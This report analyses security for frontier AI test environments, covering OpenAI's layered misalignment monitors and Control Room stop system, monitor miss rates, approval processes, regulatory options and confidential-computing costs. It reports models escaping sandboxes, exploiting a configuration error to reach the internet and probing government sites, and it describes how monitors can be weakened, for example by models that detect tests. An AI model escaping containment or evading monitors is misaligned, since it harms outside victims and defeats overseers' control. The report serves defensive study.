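OpenAI's monitoring covers far more activity. The company now monitors every internal use of its models that involves tools, and all activity by its most capable research models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), which summarizes OpenAI's November post *Managing frontier AI risk*. If one of those research models reaches the internet, the system automatically alerts security staff and pauses the work.

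OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers, followed by a human response:

- Activation probes look for warning signs in the model's internal activity.
- A second model reviews what the first one is doing.
- An investigative agent examines suspicious cases.
- An automated investigation goes further into them.

The order suggests a funnel, in which cheap checks cover nearly everything and expensive ones handle what is left.

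A separate system controls whether a run can continue. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central register of every job in which a model produces output on the company's research infrastructure, including training, evaluation and data processing. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), explains how a stop works. Depending on the risk, the monitors either raise an alert or pause the job themselves by sending its number to Control Room. When the job next requests output from the model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't.

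A stop takes up to 35 seconds because the software keeps a temporary copy of each permission, and OpenAI is trying to remove the delay. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again. This resembles AU-5(4), the automatic stop when logging fails. By November, Control Room covered all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company was extending it to other research.

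Thirty-five seconds is long enough for a model to do damage. At an illustrative 50 words a second, it could write another 1,750 words, and a destructive command needs only a few. Because Control Room works by cutting off the model's output, a program the model has already started might also keep running unless something else stops it. The network limits around the sandbox therefore still matter.

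The bigger delays come before the 35 seconds begin. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff let a run continue despite an alert about the test that later led to the Hugging Face break-in. A faster stop would not have changed that decision, but automatic pausing might have, because someone would then have had to justify restarting the run.

OpenAI did better in a later case. Its monitors detected a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. This was a much stronger reaction than in July, when cyber tests resumed within two days. But one detection doesn't show how many cases the monitors missed. EconoTimes also reports that California has sued OpenAI over what the state says are at least 80 escapes from testing environments. An authorizing official would want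 to know how many of those a monitor stopped in time.

### How much a monitor misses

Measuring how well a monitor works is difficult because testers need examples of the harmful behavior it should catch. Before a model is in use there are no real examples, so developers make them up. *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), by AISI's red team, reports that the same monitor missed between 0.2 and 23 percent of successful attacks, depending on how the testers had generated them.

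Out of 1,000 attacks, that is the difference between missing 2 and missing 230. A lab could honestly report either number. An official who receives a single miss rate should ask who wrote the attacks and whether they knew how the monitor works. The official should probably also plan around the worse end of the range.

False alarms also limit monitoring. If a monitor wrongly flagged one in a thousand harmless transcripts, a scan as large as Anthropic's, which covered 481 million transcripts, would produce about 481,000 false alerts. One person checking 100 a day would need around 20 working years to review them. This is a good reason to use several layers of review, but each layer that dismisses alerts can also dismiss a real one.

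Monitoring also takes computing power. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports a 20 percent increase in OpenAI's overhead during development.

Independence is another weak point. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that developers often build monitors from their own internal models. A monitor closely related to the model it watches may share its blind spots or, in the worst case, its aims. The paper proposes that outside evaluators work inside the company and test six claims about its monitors, including that they cover every internal use, would detect a model running without authorization, and can be trusted. The evaluator Apollo Research has announced a pilot of this kind with OpenAI.

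Coverage is a sensible place to start, because a monitor's error rate doesn't account for machines that have no monitor. An ordinary control assessor could check coverage by comparing the list of running jobs with the list of monitored ones. Assessing whether the monitor would catch a capable model that was trying to hide requires a specialist. The government process already lets the authorizing official choose different assessors for different controls.

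The models are also becoming harder to monitor. In May 2026 AISI warned that the foundations of AI oversight would probably erode without intervention, and it has since tracked the properties that oversight depends on when testing unreleased models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

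A monitor that reads a model's reasoning text depends on the model writing its plans there in a form others can follow. Monitors are also harder to test if models detect the test, because a model may then behave differently and the monitor's score may not predict its performance in real use.

Unlike most security controls, a monitor can become less effective when a new model arrives, even if nobody has changed the monitor. Its measured error rate should therefore apply only to the model it was tested on, and someone should measure it again before the next model gets access to tools. OpenAI does something similar before it lets employees use a model outside the research environment. EconoTimes reports that the company tests both the model's behavior and whether the monitors can detect unsafe actions. The check matters more at that stage because employees can then use the model with access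 to the internet and company systems.

### Traffic too heavy to inspect

Ordinary corporate security relies heavily on inspecting network traffic. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a report from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, warns that this may be infeasible at the speeds of an AI cluster. Most of the traffic flows between machines inside the cluster, and the networks that connect the chips have no points where traffic can be inspected.

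Some rough arithmetic supports the warning. A server with eight AI chips, each with a network connection that carries 400 billion bits per second, sends 400 gigabytes every second at full load, or about 35 petabytes a day. A cluster may have thousands of such servers. Storing all of that data for later review is infeasible, and inspecting it in transit would slow down the work the network is meant to speed up.

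Traffic leaving the cluster is far easier to monitor. The link in the draft SL5 standard's example carries 1 million bits per second, or about 11 gigabytes a day, so a lab could keep a full copy of everything that crosses it on a few ordinary disks. The commands agents issue are text, and a monitor can read them without inspecting the network between the chips. The objection is therefore strong for a cluster that trains large models, the kind the think tank's report covers, but much weaker for a small one that runs evaluations.

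*Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends starting from NIST's high baseline and writing an overlay that identifies where the usual monitoring won't work and what replaces it. Its other proposals focus on areas that can still be inspected. Labs should guard the storage that holds checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) as strictly as their most privileged systems. They should also isolate the management network, which administrators use to control the servers, and monitor it wherever possible.

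This leaves the interior mostly unwatched. An intruder who controlled two servers in the same cluster could pass data between them over the fast network with little chance of anyone noticing, so the lab would have to detect the intruder entering or the data leaving. That seems acceptable if the exits are few and narrow, but much less so on a general research cluster that hundreds of people access from their laptops.

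The agents in OpenAI's incident left their messages in the shared software service, where ordinary logs could record them, so they didn't need the fast network. Labs can collect far more evidence from such services than from the links between chips, so they should review the supporting services' logs first.

Responding quickly is also difficult because staff may hesitate to stop a large cluster and waste expensive computing time. The think tank's report suggests writing response plans in advance for events such as stolen weights or a sabotaged training run. Each plan should name the person who may stop the work and state what evidence is enough to do so, so that nobody has to weigh the cost of idle chips during an incident.

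The monitoring tools also need protection. In the supercomputer design that Guo and Tomlinson start from, these tools share a zone with the software that configures the servers, so someone who took over that zone could change the cluster and erase the record of the change. Immediately copying the logs to a separate machine that the cluster's administrators can't alter is an inexpensive precaution and works at any traffic speed.

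## What audits, interviews and comparative studies found about approval

Monitoring begins only after a system is approved, and people who go through government approval complain most about how slow it is. Carroll, a major who held a Space Force fellowship at the Georgetown center, gives the fullest account of why. The account draws on government documents, academic papers, congressional testimony, news reports and the experience of officials, program managers and contractors. Carroll organizes the material around a hypothetical case in which a program manager wants to supply Air Force, Army and Navy units with a commercial drone swarm that uses AI.

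The study's main limitation is that nobody seems to have measured the delay. Carroll searched public and internal government repositories for baseline figures and found none for the whole process or any stage of it. Estimates vary partly because people count from different dates. Program managers count from the day they award the contract, officials from the day they receive a complete file, and contractors from the day they learn what they have to do. The same project could take thirty months by the program managers' count and four by the officials'.

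The most concrete numbers come from a cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects, which took up to 36 months. More than half lost time waiting for credentials or access to web portals, and unclear or inaccessible expectations were one reason given for those that took over a year. Because 36 months is the maximum and one firm's clients are not a random sample, the survey is better evidence of what causes delays than of how long they usually last.

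### Why most of the delay comes before the assessment

The hypothetical program manager first has to find an authorizing official who can sign the approval, and no central directory lists them. The Air Force alone has had more than two dozen, divided by mission area, and a drone swarm that guards a base might fall under the official for aircraft or one for base security. Some officials have a backlog of more than a year. Program managers therefore ask around for any official who will take their program, a practice known as "authorizing official shopping", and they have an incentive to pick one who requires less.

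Next, the manager has to find out what that official wants. The forms may be on a portal that requires its own credentials, and some offices restrict access even to blank templates. Carroll compares the process to taking an exam without a syllabus, because each official cares most about a subset of the control catalog and that subset is rarely written down.

Meanwhile, the government may already have signed a contract with the supplier. Carroll cites a 2021 GAO review in which three of five weapons programs had awarded contracts without specific cybersecurity requirements. When the requirements emerge later, the contractor has to redesign the product and the government has to amend the contract. Disagreements over how to rate the system's sensitivity add to the delay. Many managers choose the stricter rating as a precaution, because switching to it halfway through is more disruptive than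 starting with it.

By comparison, the assessor in Carroll's scenario sets aside one or two weeks for the review and finishes within about a month. The file then joins another queue, since an official may be responsible for hundreds of systems with only a handful of staff. An official with 300 systems would have to make about two decisions a week if each authorization lasted three years, and more than one every working day if each lasted one year.

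Carroll concludes that the first half of the process takes a disproportionate share of the time for a first authorization. The chart behind this is notional and based on practitioners' accounts, but the conclusion fits the survey. It also explains why advertisements for an "ATO in a day" can be true. They describe programs that already have an authorization, a relationship with an official and automated paperwork, all of which a lab building its first secure cluster lacks.

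Most of these causes come from the size of the US military, so they are a weak argument against formal approval at an AI company. A lab with one signer and one set of forms would avoid nearly all of them. Carroll reports that intelligence agencies can be faster because they have flatter organizations, a single process and shared services that programs must use. A contractor that builds test environments for several AI companies is in a worse position, because each customer may want its own controls in its own format.

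Inheritance also saves time. According to Carroll, software designed for a platform that the government has already approved can inherit more than 80 percent of its controls from that platform. This figure is for such software, so a new cluster of AI chips would probably inherit much less at first. The second and third test environments on that cluster could come closer to that percentage.

Approval is inconsistent as well as slow. Some assessors approve a system over the telephone, others read documents, and others inspect the equipment. Carroll describes assessors who demanded paperwork about physical hardware for systems that run in a cloud, and officials who judge a program's rigor by whether its file looks familiar. Such an assessor might approve something like OpenAI's shared software service because its documents were in order. A lab needs at least one assessor who understands how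 AI agents use the systems around them, even if that person has no experience with government paperwork.

### What a first authorization costs

There is little data on cost. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) gathered estimates from selected agencies and cloud companies of what it cost to pursue a FedRAMP authorization, which ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions. GAO found few figures for actual spending and attributed part of the spread to different methods of counting. The White House budget office had never told agencies which costs to track.

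This is the nearest thing to a public price for a first authorization, but it does not transfer well to AI labs because a cloud service differs from a research cluster. A lab that already has good security would mostly pay for documents and assessors, while another might have to rebuild its network. A bill of several million dollars would be minor for a company that spends billions on chips, but it could shut out a small evaluator. For a leading lab, the loss of researchers' time and the delay to their experiments would probably matter more than the bill.

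The cost of hiring also delays approval. Carroll, drawing on the GAO's work, reports that agencies wanted new cloud services but would not sponsor their authorization because they would have had to hire more staff or contractors.

Some agencies bypass the approval process. Agencies' use of FedRAMP authorizations rose by 60 percent between 2019 and 2023, according to GAO, but nine agencies reported using cloud services that the program had not authorized. A slow process can therefore leave an organization less secure than a less demanding one that everyone follows. In a lab, a researcher might similarly copy a model to an ordinary server because the approved cluster has a three-month queue.

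### Why officials rarely accept each other's work

Reciprocity should remove much of this expense. The Pentagon encouraged it in a 2024 playbook, which tells officials to take disputes to the department's chief information officer. Carroll finds that reciprocity still often fails.

Officials want different controls and paperwork, even for similar systems. They can't search each other's files, so they may not know that a usable assessment exists. If they find one, the original official has to grant access, and someone has to work out by hand which parts apply to the new setting. Nothing rewards an official for this effort. Programs often give up, start a new file and upload their old documents again. In Carroll's scenario, an Army official reads the Air Force's file on the drones, dislikes its format and methods, and refuses to authorize the system.

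In a law for fiscal year 2023, Congress told agencies to presume that a FedRAMP authorization is adequate, but this applies only to unclassified cloud services. In the law for 2025, it directed the military to write a policy requiring officials to accept security analysis from other parts of the department. Carroll was still describing failed reciprocity in August 2026.

FedRAMP has done better because one program defines the assessment and stores the results where hundreds of agencies can use them. But GAO, which surveyed 24 agencies and 47 cloud providers for a 2019 review, warned that agencies would probably keep applying the requirements inconsistently until the program's managers dealt with its problems. There are few enough AI companies and test institutes that they can agree on a common format before each invents its own, which is much easier than merging several formats later.

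### Blame for breaches but not for delay

An authorizing official may take the blame if someone breaks into a system they approved, but they risk almost nothing by asking for another document. Carroll points out that the military has had no mechanism to hold these officials accountable for the consequences of delay, and that they don't pay for the controls they demand. One former intelligence officer said on a podcast that they firmly believed civilians had died while software fixes waited for approval. This is one person's judgment, not an established finding, but it suggests that withholding approval can also do harm.

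A simple formula describes the signer's position. Let *p* be the chance that approval leads to a breach, *B* the cost of a breach to the signer, and *D* the cost of further delay to the signer. A purely self-interested official approves when:

*p* × *B* < *D*

In the military *D* is close to zero, so even a tiny chance of a breach is a reason to wait.

The same formula gives the opposite result in an AI company. Executives want the test finished so they can release the model, and they decide the signer's pay and promotion, so *D* is large. *B* may be small, because much of the harm from a stolen model, or from one that attacks another company, falls on outsiders. The signer is then tempted to approve too much. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), notes that competition gives labs a reason to skimp on security, and that former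 employees have described a lax approach driven by the wish not to slow down.

This difference matters for anyone copying recent government reforms. The defense act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to set deadlines for authorizations, create a way to appeal delays, and explain them in writing. It also requires reports to Congress twice a year on approvals and denials. Carroll considers it the only reform so far that directly changes officials' incentives. It raises *D*, which makes sense for officials who have no reason to hurry. A lab would more likely need to raise *B*, for instance by reporting each approval to the board with the signer's name and withholding part of the signer's pay until the tests have ended without an incident.

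### Should the security chief sign?

The obvious candidate for approver at a lab is the chief security officer. The draft SL5 standard already assigns approval of secure buildings to that officer or the site's security manager. The chief knows the systems, can order repairs and can decide quickly. The job also makes the chief somewhat more cautious than other executives, since a security chief who loses the company's most valuable model will probably be fired. Someone from outside the security team might not understand the file.

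On the other hand, the chief's own staff usually build and run many of the controls, so a chief who signs is accepting the risk in the department's own work. A chief who promised to fix a weakness last year might prefer not to record that it is still there. The chief also reports to the executives who want the result, and thinks mainly about theft. In the 2026 incidents, the greater danger was what the models did to other people's computers, which a security department may not see as its responsibility.

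A better arrangement for the most dangerous tests would separate the two jobs. The security chief would give a written opinion, and nobody could approve the system without it. A senior executive who runs neither the cluster nor the model's development, and who can take a dispute to the board, would sign the approval. This resembles the chief information officer's role when the Pentagon authorizes a high-risk system. The signer would still not be independent, because the company employs both people, but pressure would be easier to detect because overruling the security chief would leave a record.

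This would be excessive for an evaluator with twenty employees. Its security chief could sign the approval if an outside assessor had tested the environment and the customer could read the results.

### What other industries found

Mitch and colleagues set out to compare seven US security regimes, though their overview lists eight. These cover chemical plants, the power grid, nuclear reactors, contractors with classified information, other sensitive defense data, federal cloud services, health records and payment cards. They also held 17 interviews with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025. They spoke to relatively few current employees of AI labs, and had too little public data to conclude firmly which regime produces the best security.

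Their clearest lesson is that self-assessment is unreliable. The Pentagon at first let contractors attest to their own compliance with its cybersecurity rules. In 2019 its inspector general audited a sample of them and found that they had not consistently put the required controls in place. Some lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication. The Department of Health and Human Services likewise found widespread noncompliance when it began auditing health care organizations instead of relying on their own assessments. These organizations were legally or contractually obliged to comply, so there is little reason to expect better from a lab that assesses its own security without any obligation.

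Independent checks can be poor too. In 2024 the health department's inspector general found that the department's audits were too narrow to show whether electronic records were safe. Researchers who tested the scanning tools used for payment card certification found that some missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates. An assessor for a lab should therefore have to prove that their method works, perhaps by finding a weakness planted in a spare copy of the environment.

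People who worked under these regimes disagreed about how detailed the rules should be. A security manager found the precise requirements for classified contractors easy to understand and follow. Others considered precise rules too rigid, and one expert warned that they encourage box-ticking. Rules that set only a goal leave more room for judgment, but someone has to decide whether each plan is good enough. For a test cluster, precise rules suit things an assessor can check in a minute, such as whether a machine can open an outside web page. Setting a goal suits harder problems better, such as detecting a model that is trying to hide.

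From these cases, Mitch and colleagues developed four models for AI companies. The ratings in the table are their judgments and not measurements.

| Model | How it would work | Security | Compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new law covers all developers of high-risk models | High | High | High |
| Authorization for federal use | Developers must qualify before agencies use their models | Medium | Medium | Medium |
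| Industry certification | A consortium sets standards and certifies those that join | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Voluntary collaboration | Government offers help, such as intelligence and test attacks, but sets no binding rules | Low | Low | Low |

Under the government-enforced model, developers in the top tier would submit a security plan and undergo audits and government-run test attacks. A regulator could fine them or suspend training after severe or repeated violations. The example sorts developers by the amount of computing used in training, with the top tier above 10^26 operations. That is a poor guide for test environments because a model whose safeguards researchers have removed would fall into the same tier as the version on sale, although its theft would do more harm.

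Authorization for federal use looks most like the government's existing process, since it would extend FedRAMP to AI developers. It would also address a gap that Mitch and colleagues mention in a footnote. Federal agencies can already use OpenAI and Anthropic models through approved cloud services, but the companies don't have to apply the full set of controls to the environments where they develop those models. A federal cloud authorization is therefore no evidence that a lab's research cluster is secure. This option's weakness is that a company could avoid it by giving up its government customers.

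The paper doesn't choose among the options. It argues that the choice should depend mainly on how dangerous policymakers think AI could become and whether the market already gives companies enough reason to protect it. The incidents of 2026, which happened after the paper was written, strengthen the case for one of the binding options, at least for tests of dangerous abilities, because the victims had no contract with the developers and no say in their precautions.

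### The outside checks that exist

Some outsiders now work inside AI companies. In *An update on independent evaluators*, an October 2026 post, Anthropic announced that six people from METR had received access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station in large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

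OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

No public evidence shows that any of them is responsible for certifying the security of a computing environment. The closest known work is Apollo's pilot with OpenAI, which concerns the company's monitors. That work would help an authorizing official, but it leaves out much of the control catalog, such as physical security and the protection of stored weights. METR's access might let its staff notice a badly isolated test machine, but they have no known duty to look for one.

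The comparison with bank examiners is also limited, because a bank examiner works for an agency that can order the bank to change its behavior. METR can publish its findings, which may embarrass a company into acting, but it can't keep a cluster switched off. Giving an embedded evaluator that power over one kind of environment, such as clusters that run models without safeguards, would extend the present arrangements only slightly but greatly increase what they could prevent.

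The US government's voluntary framework examines how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks. It comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The order, published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to create a classified process for measuring these capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order's section on the framework may not be read as creating a mandatory license.

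The order does not provide for inspecting the developer's own computers. It mentions cybersecurity and insider risk as conditions on the access that developers give the government, and these conditions seem meant to protect the model while officials test it. A company could therefore complete the whole process with a test cluster open to the internet.

The framework's details may go further, but few people know them. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House met its August 1 deadline without disclosing the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The framework was still unreleased in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare whose full title calls the system "de facto" licensing. *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier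 AI Models* (Campus Technology, 2026) similarly suggests that federal leverage could turn the voluntary reviews into an industry standard. If so, companies would have to meet requirements that the public can't read.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the test questions secret, since developers could train a model to do badly on questions they had seen. The case for keeping a test environment's security requirements secret is much weaker. Carroll draws a comparison with cryptography, where engineers publish the encryption method and keep only the keys secret. A lab could likewise publish its required controls without revealing how it configures them.

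The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside the agency to catch mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI companies, and they already have secure facilities and technical staff. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

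The proposal is about assessing models, but the same centers would be good candidates to assess the environments where companies test them. Using the centers would add time and expense, and some companies would resist letting government contractors examine their clusters closely. But the centers would be more independent than an assessor that the company chooses and pays.

### How to design an approval that people will use

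A lab should publish its required controls, at least to its own staff and suppliers, before anyone buys equipment. The audits and interviews support this more clearly than any other change, because so much of the delay comes from people finding out late what an official wants. A researcher planning a new kind of test could then see, for example, that each run needs a separate software store, and budget for it.

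The list should distinguish the controls that must work on the first day from those that can follow. Carroll describes an official who demands everything at once, fearing that the team will do no more once it has approval. That fear is reasonable, but an ATO with conditions can address it, since the authorization could expire automatically if the remaining controls are not working by their deadlines. A block on internet access should work from the first day unless the official has deliberately approved a connection.

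One named person should sign for each environment, with a named deputy for absences. If two executives can approve the same kind of test, teams will learn which one approves more easily, as military programs have. When a test institute uses a company's cluster, both organizations have to accept the risk. They can agree on one list of controls and one file of evidence, and either can still refuse.

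The signer also needs a deadline, and the rules should define when that period begins. Ten working days after the file is complete might be realistic for a small environment. If the signer misses the deadline, the case should go to a more senior person rather than count as approved, because otherwise a busy signer could authorize a dangerous test by doing nothing. Recording the dates of each request, assessment and decision would take almost no effort, and within a year the lab would have the data that Carroll could not find for the entire US government.

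Frequent model releases could still create a queue. If each much more capable model ends the existing authorizations, a lab with ten test environments and six such models a year would need 60 new decisions, more than one a week. The signer could keep this manageable by reopening only the questions that a stronger model affects, such as whether it can escape the sandbox and whether the monitors still catch it, without having the server room's locks inspected again.

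Carroll would go further and replace much of the checklist with AI systems that attack the environment continuously once the critical controls are in place. This seems promising for test clusters because weaknesses may appear between inspections. But an AI attacker is a model with hacking tools, so it needs the same confinement as the models under test. Carroll also warns that people may trust its results too readily.

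Labs should reuse assessments wherever the evidence still applies. They could store assessments in the Open Security Controls Assessment Language, a NIST format that software can read, so that other organizations don't have to copy them by hand. Carroll wants the military to go beyond sharing evidence and accept existing authorizations automatically, except for a "no list" of systems, such as nuclear command and control, for which this would be too risky. An environment for a model without safeguards probably belongs on a lab's version of that list. The lab could accept another organization's assessment of the building or the login system, but given the cases at Irregular, it should do its own test of the network connection every time.

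## What measurements and lab reports show about the cost to research

Working on an authorized, hardened cluster can hinder researchers in three ways: the chips do less work per hour, each software change takes longer, and some experiments become impossible. Several groups have benchmarked the chip slowdown. There is much less evidence on delayed changes and lost experiments, although these probably hinder research more.

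### Slower chips

The best-measured control is confidential computing. The hardware shields data in memory and encrypts it on the links between chips, so even someone who controls the server can't read it. The draft SL5 standard calls for AI chips with this kind of protection.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran identical jobs on one server with eight Nvidia B200 chips, first with the protection on and then with it off. Two other studies, *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) and *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), used the older H100. In the table, throughput is the amount of text a system produces per second, and "serving" means running a finished model to answer requests.

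| Benchmark | Hardware | Workload | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Serving an 8-billion-parameter model, standard software | 34 to 39% less throughput |
| | One B200 | Serving a 72-billion-parameter model, patched software | About 1% less in most tests, 6.5% at worst |
| | Eight B200s | Serving a 229-billion-parameter model, patched software | About 3% less throughput |
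| | Eight B200s | Training a 41-billion-parameter model with 16-bit numbers | Each step takes 13% longer |
| | Eight B200s | The same training with 8-bit numbers | Each step takes 24% longer |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Serving language models | 4 to 8% less throughput |
| *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* | One H100 | Serving Mistral-7B | About 21% longer wait for an answer |
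| | One H100 | Serving Qwen3-30B-A3B | 27 to 30% longer wait |

Most of the gap between 1 percent and 39 percent comes from software. Serving programs normally copy each finished piece of text back to the main processor while the AI chip works on the next piece. With protection on, the chip has to wait for each copy to finish. When Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate worker process, the loss on a single chip fell below 1 percent.

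The other avoidable slowdown comes from sending commands to the AI chip. Each command from the main processor takes about 12 microseconds longer under protection. In one test, the software sent about 185 commands for each step of text generation, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.5. Programs that bundle the commands avoid nearly all of this delay.

Encrypting traffic between chips slowed the links by 10 to 18 percent, and software can't remove that slowdown. Training slows more than serving because the chips constantly exchange results during training. If each step took 13 percent longer, a 30-day training run would take about 34 days.

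How much performance a test loses depends partly on how much the model writes. With eight chips, the loss fell from 14 percent for answers of 256 tokens (word fragments) to about 1 percent for answers of 2,048. A long multiple-choice exam would therefore lose more than a test that asks for essays. Chrapek and colleagues found that the loss also shrinks as the system handles more requests at once and as inputs get longer, and *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same for Nvidia's H200. Waiting time matters most for agents, which can't choose their next action until the model has answered. If an agent spent all of a ten-hour run waiting for model responses, a 30 percent longer wait would stretch the run to thirteen hours.

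Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits if the overhead looks small. But they also published the 39 percent result, and the ETH Zurich-led team's figure of 4 to 8 percent on older chips makes a low single-digit figure on newer ones believable. Asad and Grunseid assumed the protection was secure and measured only its overhead.

Their figures also cover only one server. With protection on, chips in different servers lose their direct route to each other, so data has to pass through the main processors. The 13 percent figure is therefore not a reliable estimate for a training run on thousands of chips.

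Research on a model's internals may slow down much more than these headline figures suggest. In one test, protection made copying data between an AI chip and the server's main memory 15 to 19 times slower. The hypothetical model discussed earlier produces two megabytes of internal activity per word. At the speeds Asad and Grunseid report for copying data onto the chip, a server could move the activity for about 26,000 words a second without protection, and somewhere between 1,750 and 5,000 with it. Researchers can avoid much of this slowdown by analyzing the activity on the chip and copying out only the result, but they have to know in advance what they are looking for.

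Some tools stop working in protected mode. Engineers use profilers to find out why a job runs slowly, but Nvidia's profiler turns off chip-level tracing in this mode because the traces could leak data. A lab could first tune its programs on an unprotected machine with a harmless model, though problems specific to protected mode would still be hard to diagnose.

These benchmarks don't measure the effect of the rest of a control baseline, such as detailed logging, malware scanning and network filtering. Supercomputer centers run such tools on similar hardware, so measurements from them would be the best guide. The NIST draft by Guo and Tomlinson compares supercomputers with AI data centers, but it analyzes threats and doesn't measure performance. A lab can measure the performance loss from its own controls with Asad and Grunseid's method, which is to run the same job twice on the same machine,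 changing only the control. It should restart the machine between runs, because one of their early runs showed a 16 percent loss when the true loss was 2 percent.

### Slower changes

Offline research adds waiting time that chip benchmarks don't measure. Someone has to review each revision of the code, approve any new software package it needs, and carry it to the machines that hold the model. National laboratories and classified research centers have worked this way for decades, and an AI lab should ask them how long bringing in code takes on average before it designs its own process. Without their figures, the best it can do is calculate an estimate of the delay.

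**Illustration, with invented numbers.** A project needs 30 days of computing. If security controls reduce throughput by 5 percent, the computing takes 30 ÷ 0.95 days, or about 31.6, so the project finishes 1.6 days late. Now suppose the researchers also make 20 changes to their code, one after another, and each waits one day for review. That adds 20 days. In general:

extra days = *T* × *s* ÷ (1 − *s*) + *n* × *d*

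Here *T* is the computing time in days without the controls, *s* is the share of throughput lost, *n* is the number of successive changes, and *d* is the number of days each change waits.

Slower chips alone would delay the project by 20 days only if they cut its throughput by 40 percent. The reviewers could reduce the delay to the same 1.6 days by clearing each change in just under two hours. For a project like this one, a lab would gain far more from a second reviewer than from faster encryption.

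The illustration assumes that researchers can do nothing useful while they wait and that each change depends on the result of the last. Both assumptions are roughly true of exploratory work, such as looking for the part of a model that represents a dangerous topic. They are much less true of a standard test suite, where a team can submit 20 changes together and wait one day for all of them. A researcher with several projects can also switch between them, though switching makes it harder to concentrate. The same review rule could therefore slow one team severely while barely affecting another, and a lab that averages the effect across both will miss how much the first team is slowed.

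Slow software approval can also reduce computing throughput. Asad and Grunseid eliminated the 35 to 39 percent throughput loss by patching the serving software themselves, because the standard versions did not yet include the fix. On a cluster that runs only approved programs, researchers would keep losing more than a third of their throughput until the patch was approved. If approval took three months, they would lose about a month's worth of computing.

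Labs have also begun to acknowledge delays to product releases. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI accepts that its stronger evidence requirements slow down model releases, and it held back several models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Models and their safeguards now have to pass one review before moving from research to employee use and another before public release. EconoTimes doesn't report how many days these delays lasted, and they are little guide to how long a researcher waits to run an experiment.

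### The pauses of 2026

The clearest cases of lost work are the periods in which an organization stopped its own research. Apart from a two-day stop to OpenAI's cyber tests in early July, three stand out:

| Organization | When | What stopped | What resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July, end date unclear | Development of its models | Unclear |
| AISI | August to about October 1 | Its highest-risk cyber tests | Most of its evaluation work |
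| OpenAI | September 20 to October 1 | One training run, then nearly all work on its most capable models | Reinforcement learning training and internal use |

Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Associated Press) that the July halt, the first of two, followed the disclosure of the attack on Hugging Face. "Development" is a broad word, so some experiments may have continued during the halt.

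The UK institute's pause was narrower but longer. AISI disclosed its incident on August 4, and if the pause began then, it lasted about eight weeks. Some tests were probably still on hold after that, because by October 1 AISI had finished only the first phase of its security work and spoke of resuming "most" evaluation activity.

AISI postponed tests and may also have lost access to new models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports on September 25 that the institute would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. The timing suggests a connection with the incident, but the companies may have had other reasons. If the pause did contribute, a weak test environment is part of why the institute lost access to the models it exists to examine.

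AISI later reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) that both OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. AISI ran the tests with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, so its tighter security did not stop it from measuring their full ability.

OpenAI's September halt was the broadest. On September 20, an agent in a training run reached the public internet through a gap in the network filtering. According to the company's report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI first stopped that run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool-using work for its most capable models. OpenAI's safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The gap disproved the first assumption, and the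 halt was so broad because other runs also relied on it.

Most of the affected work may have stopped for only about six days. EconoTimes gives the dates of the halt as September 20 to October 1, eleven days, but Condon places the decision to halt development on September 25. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters story, dates the original incident to September 2, probably by mistake.

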